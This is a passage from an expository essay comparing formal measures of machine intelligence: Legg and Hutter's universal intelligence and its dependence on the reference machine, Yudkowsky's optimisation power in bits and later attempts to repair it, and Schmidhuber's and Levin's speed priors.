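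Legg and Hutter's expectation is most plausible where mistakes can be undone, because a capable agent then has time to recover from bad initial beliefs. Leike and Hutter cite a positive result for one class of environments in which the agent can always get back to where it was, provided that it looks further and further ahead. But E also contains traps. In the pair of environments where the first action, left or right, decides everything, skill doesn't help, and the better first move depends on which environment has more weight. The expectation is therefore a reasonable conjecture about environments where mistakes can be undone, but nobody has proved it for the full set E, and the traps are a reason to doubt it.

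Researchers could also settle the matter by agreement. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone adopt one minimal machine as a Schelling point, an option people can converge on because it stands out. Individuals could still write programs in the languages they like and use interpreters to translate them. If the agreed machine also makes the programs used in the proofs short, the constants stay small and the exact choice matters little. This works well for theorems about learning, where the constant is an added term. For Υ, agreeing on a machine would ensure that two laboratories calculate the same ranking, but it wouldn't show that the ranking is correct.

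Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that sensitivity to the choice of machine could be a feature, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one can choose a machine on which chess environments are easiest to program. On this view, there is nothing wrong with Hibbard's chess machine, provided that people know what it measures. But Υ then becomes a family of measures, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a single one.

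### The influence of short programs

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, another objection would remain. Alexander (2019) objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The first claim is true because there are infinitely many environments but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of 100 bits or less.

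The second half needs care because the cutoff depends on the machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight but allows up to twice as many programs, so the total weight at each length can fall much more slowly than the weight of a single environment. On a machine with long instructions, there may be no programs as short as 100 bits. Hibbard gives a version that holds for every machine, in which a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score.

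Hibbard draws a distinction that weakens the argument that Occam's razor justifies this weighting. On that argument, if simple environments are more probable, a measure of expected success should depend mostly on them. But the razor tells a learner to prefer short programs as explanations of what it has seen, whereas Υ uses programs as questions. Longer programs can pose harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. Similarly, medical students should suspect common diseases first, but an exam about colds would not identify the best doctors.

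I find the reply adequate if Υ is a forecast of how well an agent would do in an environment selected by coin flips. It is much weaker if Υ is supposed to measure ability, because easy environments do little to separate strong agents. Some concentration is inevitable, though, because whenever infinitely many positive weights have a finite sum, a finite number of them make up nearly all of it. Anyone averaging over infinitely many environments can choose only which ones get the most weight.

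Instead of averaging rewards across environments, Alexander treats environments as voters, each voting for the agent that earns more reward there. Arrow's impossibility theorem states that, with finitely many voters and at least three options, any voting rule that satisfies two mild conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, some rules satisfy both conditions without a dictator. These rules rely on a free ultrafilter, which specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win. No finite set is large enough, so the few simplest environments can't settle the result.

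Alexander's method removes the bias toward simplicity, but it requires choosing a free ultrafilter instead of a machine. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but cannot exhibit one, and different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different electorates may measure different types of intelligence.

### Why equal weights fail

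Environments can be weighted equally if the list of them is finite. Hibbard considers a finite list reasonable on physical grounds, citing an estimate that the universe contains no more than 10⁹⁰ bits of information. He models environments as machines with a limited number of internal states and gives all machines of the same size the same weight. He also requires that an environment never return to an earlier state while the agent is being scored. He argues that the actual universe meets this requirement because some irreversible process is always under way.

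He then proves that every agent has the same intelligence. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 0.5, whether it acts at random or plans carefully. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, the list contains another that is identical except that it gives 0 there. The agent can't tell the two apart until it reaches that state, and it never returns to use what it learned, so past rewards don't help it predict future ones.

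Hibbard's result is related to the no-free-lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready, which states that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems. Legg and Hutter had already dismissed that theorem as an objection to Υ, because their weights are unequal. Hibbard's result supports them and shows why the weights must be unequal. Without some bias toward environments with regularities, there is nothing to learn, but the result does not show that this bias has to be 2^(−K).

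Hibbard prefers to write environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and to set a minimum and maximum program length. Actions and observations would be numbers, so an agent could recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one even if nothing repeated exactly. He admits that this makes the measure favour environments like the physical world, and regards that as an advantage.

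### Punishments and a natural zero

Some of the arbitrariness in the weights affects the baseline score. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that ignores everything still earns a positive score by luck, and the size of that score depends on the machine. Alexander and Hutter remove this effect by allowing rewards between −1 and 1 and giving each environment the same weight as its dual, a mirror image that pays −r wherever the original pays r.

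Their machine requires every program to begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. After POS, it runs the program normally. After NEG, it reverses the sign of every reward. An environment and its reward-reversed dual therefore have programs of equal length, and so equal weights. An agent that ignores rewards behaves identically in both, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other and its score is exactly 0.

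The random agent gets this score, as it should, but so does Deep Blue, because it chooses moves from the position on the board and ignores rewards. Its wins in the dual game, where winning is punished, cancel out its wins at chess. With a symmetric machine, the score therefore measures only the ability to learn the goal from rewards, and skill at a fixed goal adds nothing to it.

Scores can also be negative. An agent that reliably seeks out punishment scores as far below 0 as its reward-seeking counterpart scores above. Alexander and Hutter compare such an agent to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false test, which is as hard as getting every question right. They treat the score as a measure of performance and its absolute value as an equally valid measure of the ability to push rewards to either extreme.

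Leike and Hutter asked what properties a good reference machine should have, and Alexander and Hutter offer symmetry as one answer. Symmetry fixes the zero point, but it does little to narrow the choice of machine, because the POS and NEG keywords can make any universal machine symmetric. Hibbard's chess machine, for example, would then give a quarter of the weight to chess and a quarter to chess with the rewards reversed.

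### Weighting by relevance

If someone has to choose the weights anyway, they could choose them openly, by asking which environments matter. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did this in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He wanted a notion of intelligence that better fits people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for particular environments and goals.

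*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) sets out a measure, pragmatic general intelligence, that weights environments and goals separately. One distribution gives the weight of each environment, and another gives the weight of each goal within a given environment. An agent's score is its expected performance on goals and environments drawn from these distributions, over the time-scales natural to the goals. A second version also accounts for the computation spent. Separate weights are useful because the same environment can suit many goals. For example, a courier and a burglar may work in the same city, but a measure of practical intelligence might give their goals very different weights.

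The formula doesn't specify where the two distributions come from, and the ranking can depend on them. Suppose a specialist scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else, while a generalist scores 0.6 at everything. The specialist ranks higher only if chess has more than 60% of the weight. The measure is as relative as Υ with a free choice of machine, but assumptions are much easier to see in a list of weights.

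AIXI could lose its top score under the hard limit that Genewein and colleagues discuss, which counts only tasks of "current and future human interest". If AIXI still considers every computable environment, an agent given the shorter list from the start can beat it. Restricting AIXI's hypotheses to the same list would restore its first place, but its learning guarantees would then no longer cover environments missing from the list, and a list of future human interests would almost certainly leave something out.

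Reweighting, the softer option, does little harm to prediction by comparison. Suppose half of the total weight goes to human tasks and every other environment keeps half of its old weight. By Solomonoff's theorem, this raises the upper limit on a predictor's total squared error in those other environments by only about 0.35. Reweighting can still be dangerous, because a dogmatic prior is also a soft reweighting. It too leaves every environment with some weight, which protects prediction but does not ensure that an agent will explore.

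Genewein and colleagues note that the choice of machine, often considered irrelevant in the limit, may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximately universal predictor or agent on it. The data selected would then largely determine which environments the system treats as likely.

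## Measuring optimisation power in bits

Optimisation power can be measured without weighting environments, by taking one result in one domain and estimating how hard it would have been to reach by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for his warnings about superintelligence, proposed this measure in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The term "optimization power" also has two other meanings, which causes some confusion. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, uses it for Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for the effort that goes into improving a system.

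### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

The measure starts from a list of possible outcomes, ranked by preference. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divides by the total number of outcomes, and takes minus the base-two logarithm:

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes)

Suppose there are eight outcomes and an agent gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is 1/4 and the score is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because every outcome is at least as good. If only one in a million outcomes is at least as good as the one the agent gets, the score is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits.

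Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no other arrangement of those atoms would be a vehicle. Even reshuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always stop it from working. The Corolla therefore scores very highly, although it is not the best possible car.

Where outcomes are continuous or unequally likely, a probability replaces the count. If p is a baseline distribution that describes what happens without optimisation, then

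OP(x) = −log₂ (probability under p of an outcome at least as good as x)

and 2 bits means a one-in-four chance of doing this well anyway. Yudkowsky interprets the number as a degree of surprise, namely how surprised an observer should be by the outcome if nothing had been optimising for it. He thinks it useful to call something an optimiser when its goals are a better guide to the result than its inner workings. Someone playing against Deep Blue can't predict its moves, but can predict that the game will end in a win for Deep Blue.

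A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a surprising outcome is not always evidence of an optimiser. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we find a 10-bit outcome. Chance produces an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 tries, but the finding is still evidence against an optimiser, which would have done far better. To judge whether an optimiser was present, we need to compare how probable this particular outcome is with one and without one, and the bits give only part of that comparison.

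### How many tries a bit costs

If a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of outcomes is good enough, a random draw succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵇ, and blind search needs 2ᵇ draws on average. So N draws yield about log₂ N bits. Doubling the draws adds one bit, and a thousandfold increase in compute adds about 10 bits, whatever the starting point. A machine that tests a million outcomes a second reaches 20 bits in about a second and 40 bits in 13 days, but needs about 36,500 years to reach 60 bits.

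A method that exploits structure can achieve the same number of bits with far less compute. For example, a searcher trying to find a secret string of 40 binary digits needs about a trillion guesses if it guesses at random and learns only whether each guess is right or wrong. If it is told how many digits are correct, it can flip one digit at a time, keep each flip that raises the number, and identify the string within 41 guesses. Finding the string counts as 40 bits of optimisation in both cases. With a thousand times more compute, the second method could find a string of about 40,000 digits, while random guessing could find one of only about 50.

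The flipping method's advantage comes from the feedback, so the method is useless in the right-or-wrong version of the game. Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that every such advantage depends on the kind of problem. The rule of 10 bits per thousandfold increase therefore holds for blind search, but it is of little use for a system that has information about its problem.

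Two problems can be worth the same number of bits but differ greatly in difficulty. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compared subtraction with satisfiability, the problem of finding values of true and false that make a logical formula true. If each has 2¹⁰⁰ candidate answers and one solution, each is worth 100 bits. A pocket calculator can do the subtraction, but nobody knows a fast method for satisfiability that works for every formula.

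The discussion under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's posts, contains a more extreme case, in which the task is to write 10 million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation, yet a few lines of code achieve it. Writing 10 million digits that play as a pleasant song counts as fewer bits, because far more strings qualify, but it is much harder to program.

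Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems trivial only because a person thinks of the short program without noticing the effort. Someone who could only submit random strings to a tester would find it the harder of the two. He regards human "impressiveness" as a complicated notion that must be built from simpler ones such as optimisation power. He thereby defends the measure's consistency, but also concedes that the bits measure how rare a result is and not how much work it took.

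The measure in bits leaves out the resources a search uses. A commenter on *Optimization* noted that if the number of evaluations does not matter, the best algorithm is usually the one that tries everything. One answer in the 2012 discussion is that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and its deadline. If someone will destroy a machine after a year, an exhaustive search that needs a century adds very little to its score. That is correct, but then the same program has different scores after ten minutes and after ten years, so the score is not a property of the program. Yudkowsky suggested dividing by the resources used, which makes the result a measure of efficiency.

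### What chance would have done

The score also depends on the baseline. Suppose someone puts ten books in alphabetical order. If the possible outcomes are "sorted" and "unsorted", this scores 1 bit. If they are the 3,628,800 possible arrangements, it scores 21.8 bits. If a librarian sorts the shelf every evening and succeeds 99% of the time, the books would almost certainly have ended up in order anyway, so sorting them scores about 0.01 bits.

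The first two answers differ only in how finely they divide the outcomes. Yudkowsky takes random selection as his base case, which needs a measure over the outcomes. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* asked how to choose one when real solutions are not discrete objects that anyone can count. The third answer avoids this problem because splitting an outcome into finer ones leaves its total probability unchanged. *Optimisation Measures* (mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) takes this approach, with a default distribution that describes what would happen if the agent did not act. However, someone has to judge what would have happened, such as whether the librarian would still have come, and two well-informed people can disagree.

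Yudkowsky thinks people apply a baseline of their own without noticing. They treat solutions that are obvious to a human as if they were likely to arise by chance, so a solution impresses them only if it would have taken them effort to find. In 2008 he used this to explain why many people said AI had made no progress. The programs of the time did far better than random selection but worse than the obvious human answer, so they seemed stupid.

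He also accepts that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) argues that such a definition cannot help anyone identify the pace of AI development. The objection is fair, since a number that moves from 1 to 22 depending on the baseline can't be plotted against time until people agree on the baseline.

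### Goals, luck and wealth

To rank outcomes, one has to know what the agent wants. If any goal could be attributed to it, any sequence of 30 coin flips would count as a 30-bit achievement by a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's answer, borrowed from data compression, is that a claim about what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens, even after counting the length of the claim. Describing a preference for one particular sequence of 30 flips takes about 30 bits, as many as the sequence itself, so assuming such a mind doesn't shorten the description. If the length of the claim isn't counted, the choice of goal can become absurd. In the 2012 discussion, someone suggested crediting each agent with whichever goal gives it the highest score, and then saw that every agent's goal would be to obey the laws of physics.

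An observer can sometimes recognise optimisation without knowing the final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery whose cables are flexible superconductors that carry huge currents at high temperatures. An observer could see that the cables are superb at moving electricity without knowing what the aliens wanted it for. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also address the problem of unknown goals, using a technique from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. Their measure applies both when an agent's utility function is known and when there is only a set of candidates.

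The measure also rewards luck. A lottery player who matches six numbers out of 49 scores 23.7 bits, because the chance of doing so is one in 13,983,816. Even an agent that picks at random among eight equally likely outcomes averages about 1.1 bits, because only the worst outcome scores zero.

Yudkowsky deals with luck by measuring plans separately from outcomes. For a plan, one compares expected utilities:

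OP(plan) = −log₂ (share of possible plans with at least as high an expected utility)

If the lottery player's only options were to buy a ticket or keep the money, and the ticket cost more than the average prize, then buying was the worse plan and scores 0 bits, even if the ticket won. A ranking is enough to score a final outcome, but the plan measure scores gambles, so it requires the probability of each outcome and a utility function, which states how much better one outcome is than another. An assessor who knows less than the agent will underrate its plans, and the main sign of this is that the agent keeps doing better than the assessor expected.

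The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. One reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since the buyer of a phone uses the work of the engineers who designed it. Another said he might build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but perhaps only a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky said this was why he preferred to speak of optimisation processes. Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and the bits belong to all of that together. This is a reasonable way to credit the whole, but it gives no rule for dividing the credit, which we need in order to compare two agents. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, not as raw bits in a single domain.

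### Adding the size of the improvement

A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the case of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and concludes that nobody need fear such an AI. Several readers defended the measure. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. They argued that the gain is small because the problem leaves little room for improvement, and that the AI is as good a searcher as its score indicates. The bits describe the search correctly, but predicting its effect on the world also requires the utilities.

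mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that includes them. They compare the default distribution p with the distribution pₐ that results from an action a. To apply Yudkowsky's measure to an action, they take the average of OP(x) over the outcomes that the action may produce.

One of their examples shows a defect in this measure. Three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, each with a default probability of 1/3. A safe action guarantees the middle outcome, while a risky action gives the worst or the best outcome with equal probability. The safe action has an expected utility of 3, and the risky action has an expected utility of 2, which is below even the default of 2.33. Yet the risky action scores higher, with half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits, against log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, for the safe action.

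Their first repair weights each outcome by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst outcome, w:

OP(x) = −log₂ ( Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)), over outcomes y at least as good as x / Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)), over all y )

This measures what share of the default expected utility, above the minimum, comes from outcomes at least as good as x. In the example, the safe action now scores 0 and the risky one 0.40, so the order is still wrong. The score also depends on outcomes that cannot happen. Adding a fourth outcome with probability zero and a utility of −1,000 raises the score of the best outcome from 0.81 to 1.58 bits. As the added outcome gets worse, the score approaches Yudkowsky's original value, not zero as the 2023 post reports, so an impossible outcome, which should not affect the score, cancels the repair.

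Alex Altair had tried another route in 2012, based on how fast expected utility grows. Adapted to a single action, his measure is

OP = (Eₐ(u) − E(u)) / |E(u)|

where E(u) is the expected utility under the default and Eₐ(u) the expected utility after the action. The safe action scores 0.29 and the risky one −0.14, which is the right order with the right signs. But a utility function has no natural zero, so adding 10 to every utility describes exactly the same preferences, and it cuts the safe action's score to 0.05.

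John Wentworth converts utilities into bits directly by giving each outcome x a probability proportional to 2^u(x). Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code built for those probabilities, and each extra unit of expected utility saves exactly one bit. This does not provide a scale, because doubling every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but doubles the number of bits saved.

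The most promising repair came from Scott Garrabrant. It starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals, and credits the agent with the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good. For the disturbance it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as q gives less probability to things that p makes likely. An action that raises expected utility then scores

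OP = the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all p′ with an expected utility of at least Eₐ(u)

In the example, the smallest change that raises expected utility to 3 moves a sixth of the probability from the worst outcome to the best. Its divergence is 0.14 bits, which is the safe action's score. The agent gets no credit for any further disturbance. An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, equal in size to the smallest disturbance that would restore expected utility to the default level. The risky action scores −0.02 bits. Oddly, guaranteeing the best outcome scores infinitely many bits, because it gives zero probability to outcomes that the default allows. Yudkowsky's measure gives it 1.58 bits.

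### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also asked whether any measure could have all the properties they wanted, and wrote down six formal conditions. The score should change smoothly with the probabilities and utilities. It should stay the same if someone multiplies every utility by a positive number, or adds a constant to every utility. It should be zero when expected utility is unchanged, and higher when expected utility is higher. Finally, if an agent chooses between two actions at random, the score should be the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by their probabilities.

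| Measure | Safe action | Risky action | Conditions it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 0.58 | 0.79 | smoothness, zero point, ordering |
| Weighted by utility | 0 | 0.40 | smoothness, zero point, ordering |
| Altair | 0.29 | −0.14 | adding a constant |
| Garrabrant | 0.14 | −0.02 | averaging |

A measure can satisfy all six, but only if it has the form

OP = c · (Eₐ(u) − E(u))

where c is a positive number that may depend on the default and the utility function, but not on the action. The averaging condition means that the score of an action is the average of scores for its possible outcomes. The ordering condition means that these outcome scores rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The zero condition then determines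 the constant, and only the factor c remains free.

The post calls this an impossibility because of a seventh, informal condition, that the measure should be interesting and not just repeat expected utility. That last step is a judgement, and mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe it as moderately strong evidence. A clever choice of c might still help compare different goals, but it cannot help within one situation, because c never changes which action scores higher or by what ratio.

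Any new measure therefore has to drop one of these conditions. Garrabrant's proposal drops averaging, so the score of a gamble is no longer built from the scores of single outcomes. Altair has argued for dropping utilities and using only rankings, which means accepting that a gamble scoring 0.79 bits can be worse than doing nothing. This is not a defect if the goal is to measure how improbable a result was.

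In Yudkowsky's version, bits also add up across independent targets, a property that the six conditions leave out. Hitting a one-in-a-thousand target counts as about 10 bits, so hitting two, a one-in-a-million event, counts as about 20. Claude Shannon required the same of information, and mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider sequences of such targets the best direction for further work. The sum can mislead, though, because Deep Blue's total grows with every game it wins, while its programmers, as Yudkowsky remarks, did their work only once.

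### Bits compared with Υ

The LessWrong Wiki relates Legg and Hutter's definition to Yudkowsky's idea of cross-domain optimisation, but the two formulas measure different things. Legg and Hutter's Υ averages reward over environments, while Yudkowsky's bits measure how unlikely it is to do as well by chance. If an environment gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, it adds its full weight to every agent's Υ, but the result is worth 0 bits. Finding a 20-digit binary password that raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.51 is worth 20 bits but adds only 0.01 to V, the expected total reward.

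The Two Coins Game shows how far value and bits can diverge. If a hundred rounds with fair coins share a total prize of 1, a player who always guesses one head has a value of 0.5 and can expect to win 50 rounds. A random guesser wins a third of the rounds on average and has a chance of about 1 in 2,400 of winning at least 50, so the result counts as about 11 bits. If a thousand rounds share the same prize, the value is still 0.5, but winning 500 of them counts as about 89 bits. Any steady advantage over chance, however slight, can produce any number of bits if the game is long enough.

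Yudkowsky notes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that utilities have no common scale, so average utility can't be used to compare minds that want different things. He also chose not to simply use average utility because he wanted to recognise intelligence by observation, without assuming a utility function in advance. Legg and Hutter get a common scale by stipulating that the environment sets the goal and that total reward cannot exceed 1.

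To turn bits in one domain into a score across domains, one has to add most of what Υ already contains: a set of environments, a weight w(μ) for each, and a goal in each. A baseline is also necessary, and the obvious candidate is the random agent. The score of an agent π would then be

B(π) = Σ w(μ) · (average bits that π achieves in μ, relative to the random agent)

If a goal only ranks states, the ranks cannot be averaged over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that one can only pick a quantile of the states an agent passes through, such as the worst. Converting ranks into bits makes an average possible, but the result is an average of rarity, and someone still has to decide that rarity in one domain is comparable with rarity in another.

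A simple average also favours specialists. With three equally weighted domains, an agent that achieves 60 bits in one and none in the others averages 20 bits, so it scores higher than an agent that achieves 15 bits in each. Legg and Hutter's cap limits how far one success can compensate for failures elsewhere, but bits have no upper limit.

With infinitely many environments, this problem makes the measure unusable. A very short program can specify a version of the Two Coins Game that lasts 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rounds. Even if the whole game takes 200 bits to describe, so that its weight is 2⁻²⁰⁰, the player who always guesses one head collects more than 2⁹⁹⁰ bits in it, and this one game adds more than 2⁷⁹⁰ to the score. Longer games with short descriptions add still more, so the sum is infinite. A policy that only repeats one guess would therefore have infinite intelligence, and so would every better policy.

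One could limit the length of the games, but the score would then depend mainly on the limit. One could also replace b bits with 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, which never exceeds 1. But then 10 bits become 0.999 and 20 bits become 0.999999, so the measure hardly distinguishes a good optimiser from one that hits targets a thousand times smaller. With either change, the weights are as hard to justify as they were for Υ, and a tester can no longer work out the score from a single observed result, as Yudkowsky could with the alien cables. The tester has to place the agent in many environments and give it a goal in each.

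## Charging environments for computation time: the speed prior

Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the length of an environment's program, but not on how long it takes to run. Suppose one environment has a 10-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion), and another has a 25-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps (about a thousand). The first has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ and the second 2⁻²⁵, so the first counts 2¹⁵ (32,768) times as much. A speed prior also gives less weight to programs that run longer, so it can reverse this order.

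### Levin complexity

The usual exchange rate between length and time comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. The Levin complexity of a string x is

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂ t(p, x) }

where p ranges over all programs that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. The slow program above costs 10 + 40 = 50, and the fast one costs 25 + 10 = 35. If a weight halves with each unit of cost, the fast program now counts 2¹⁵ times as much as the slow one.

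Because Levin complexity uses the logarithm of the running time, one extra bit of program adds as much to it as doubling the running time. This rate matches the work of finding a program by trial and error. Someone searching for a program of l bits may have to try about 2ˡ candidates. Running each for t steps takes 2ˡ × t steps in all, and the logarithm of that number is l + log₂ t. Levin complexity therefore measures, on a logarithmic scale, the work of finding and running a program that one knows nothing about in advance.

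The charge for time is mild. A machine running at 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 2¹¹⁸ steps. The charge for a program that needed all of them would be 118 bits, about the length of 15 characters of text.

Kt is computable, whereas the Kolmogorov complexity K is not. If a search has found a program that prints x and whose length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is 35, only programs shorter than 35 bits can achieve a lower total. A 20-bit program can do so only if it finishes in fewer than 2¹⁵ steps. The search therefore has a finite list of programs to check, each with a step limit, so programs that would run forever can't stall it. There is always a program to start from, because some program contains the whole of x and prints it.

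### Levin search and its enormous constant

Levin applied the same trade-off to problem solving. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, describes Levin's method for problems whose solutions are quick to check. The search sets a total time limit T and gives each program of l bits a share of T × 2⁻ˡ steps. If no program solves the problem, T doubles and the search starts again. Suppose both programs from the opening example print a solution. The 25-bit program gets the 2¹⁰ steps it needs once T reaches 2³⁵, while the 10-bit program does not get enough steps until T reaches 2⁵⁰. The search therefore finds the longer program first, after fewer than 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) steps.

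Levin search is optimal in the sense that, on any class of checkable problems, it is slower than the best program by at most a constant factor, however large the problems become. But for a program of l bits, that factor is about 2ˡ. If the best program has 100 bits and runs for only 1,000 steps, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second could take tens of millions of years to find it.

Hutter later devised a search that reduces the factor to just above 1 and does not need solutions that are quick to check. It looks for proofs that a program is correct and fast, but this adds a fixed amount of computation time that may be just as prohibitive. Schmidhuber suggests viewing both methods as academic exercises showing that a guarantee about growth rates can be irrelevant in practice.

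Schmidhuber's program, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, shortens the search by reusing earlier solutions. It spends half its time extending its latest successful program and half starting afresh. On a personal computer, it took about 0.3 days to learn to write any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. Within a few more days, it had used parts of that solution to find a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks. With 30 disks, the puzzle takes over a billion moves. Levin's method can thus be useful when the solution is short in the language of the search, though Schmidhuber chose the starting instructions and the order of the tasks.

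### From a search to a prior

In 2002, Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a weighting based on the fastest way of computing data. Its basis is an algorithm called FAST, which resembles Levin search but never checks for a solution. It just runs every program forever, in phases. The computer scientists Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, set out the details. In phase i, FAST runs every string of up to i bits as a program, and a string of l bits gets 2^(i − l) steps. Phase 3 looks like this:

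| Length | Number of strings | Steps for each | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 bits | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 bits | 8 | 1 | 8 |

FAST gives each program length the same total time in a phase, so shorter programs, which are fewer, get more time each. Phase 4 reruns every program from phase 3 with twice as many steps and adds the 4-bit programs. A program of l bits that needs t steps first finishes in phase l + log₂ t, rounded up. This number is also Levin's measure of the program's complexity, so FAST produces strings in order of their Levin complexity.

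To get a prior, Schmidhuber halves the weight with each phase, because each phase takes roughly twice as much time as the one before. Within a phase, each program that prints x adds 2⁻ˡ:

S(x) = Σ 2⁻ⁱ · (sum of 2⁻ˡ over the programs that print x in phase i), summed over all phases i

The same prior can also be defined by coin tosses. A machine starts with a time limit of one step. Whenever its time runs out, it tosses a coin, doubling the limit on heads and ending the run on tails. Whenever the program needs another input bit, the machine tosses a coin to choose the bit and halves the time limit. S(x) is the probability that the output starts with x.

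The coin-tossing form shows that S penalises length twice, because each bit of a program takes two lucky tosses, one to produce the right bit and one to recover the lost time. Filan and colleagues prove that a program of l bits that takes t steps adds about 2^(−2l)/t to S, up to a constant factor. The 10-bit program with 2⁴⁰ steps then has a weight of 2^(−20 − 40), and the 25-bit program with 2¹⁰ steps has 2^(−50 − 10). Both weights are 2⁻⁶⁰, although the programs' Levin costs differ by 15.

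### A universe on a budget

Schmidhuber bases the speed prior on the assumption that a deterministic program computes the data themselves, including everything that happens in our universe, whereas Solomonoff assumed only that some program can compute the data's probabilities. Whatever runs Schmidhuber's program presumably has limited resources, so he postulates that data taking more than t steps to compute have a total probability of at most a constant divided by t. In a lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he compares this with an ordinary computer, which generates most of its data in microseconds, a few files in hours and very few in days.

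He predicts from this that the chance of the universe lasting 2ⁿ times longer than it already has is at most 2⁻ⁿ. He also predicts that apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron, must follow some fast pseudo-random program that physicists have not yet found, and that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because the universe would need too much computation to run them.

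The analogy with files is weak, because people decide what their computers run and rarely wait days for a result. S is also not the only prior that satisfies the postulate. Dividing each program's weight by t² instead of t would satisfy it too and penalise slow computations far more heavily.

The prediction about quantum computers also depends on the choice to count steps on a classical machine. The best known general methods take about 2ⁿ steps to simulate n entangled quantum bits on such a machine, so the time penalty for a world that contains 300 of them is roughly 300 bits. On a quantum reference machine, the penalty would be almost zero. The choice of machine can greatly change a measure that counts time, though it has almost no effect on K.

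### Which sequences a speed prior can learn

Schmidhuber's prior had no proven limit on its prediction errors for the kinds of data that people usually want to predict, so Filan and colleagues looked for one. They also defined a variant that charges for length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ / t, summed over all programs that print x

This variant satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate. Strings that take more than t steps to compute get a combined weight of at most 1/t, because the variant divides the weight 2⁻ˡ of each of their programs by more than t, and the undivided weights add up to at most 1.

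The variant shares a second property with the original. If some program produces a sequence quickly, much slower programs eventually contribute a negligible share of the sequence's weight, but the sequence may have to be very long first. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols in n steps, and its slow rivals need at least n² steps. The proof then limits the rivals' weight to 2¹⁰⁰/n times the fast program's weight, a bound that is uninformative until the sequence is longer than 2¹⁰⁰ symbols.

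The main theorem concerns a predictor that guesses each symbol in turn and suffers a loss of between 0 and 1 for each guess. The theorem compares it with an informed predictor that knows the true probabilities. If the informed predictor's expected total loss over n symbols is L, the variant's expected loss exceeds it by at most

2D + 2√(L · D)

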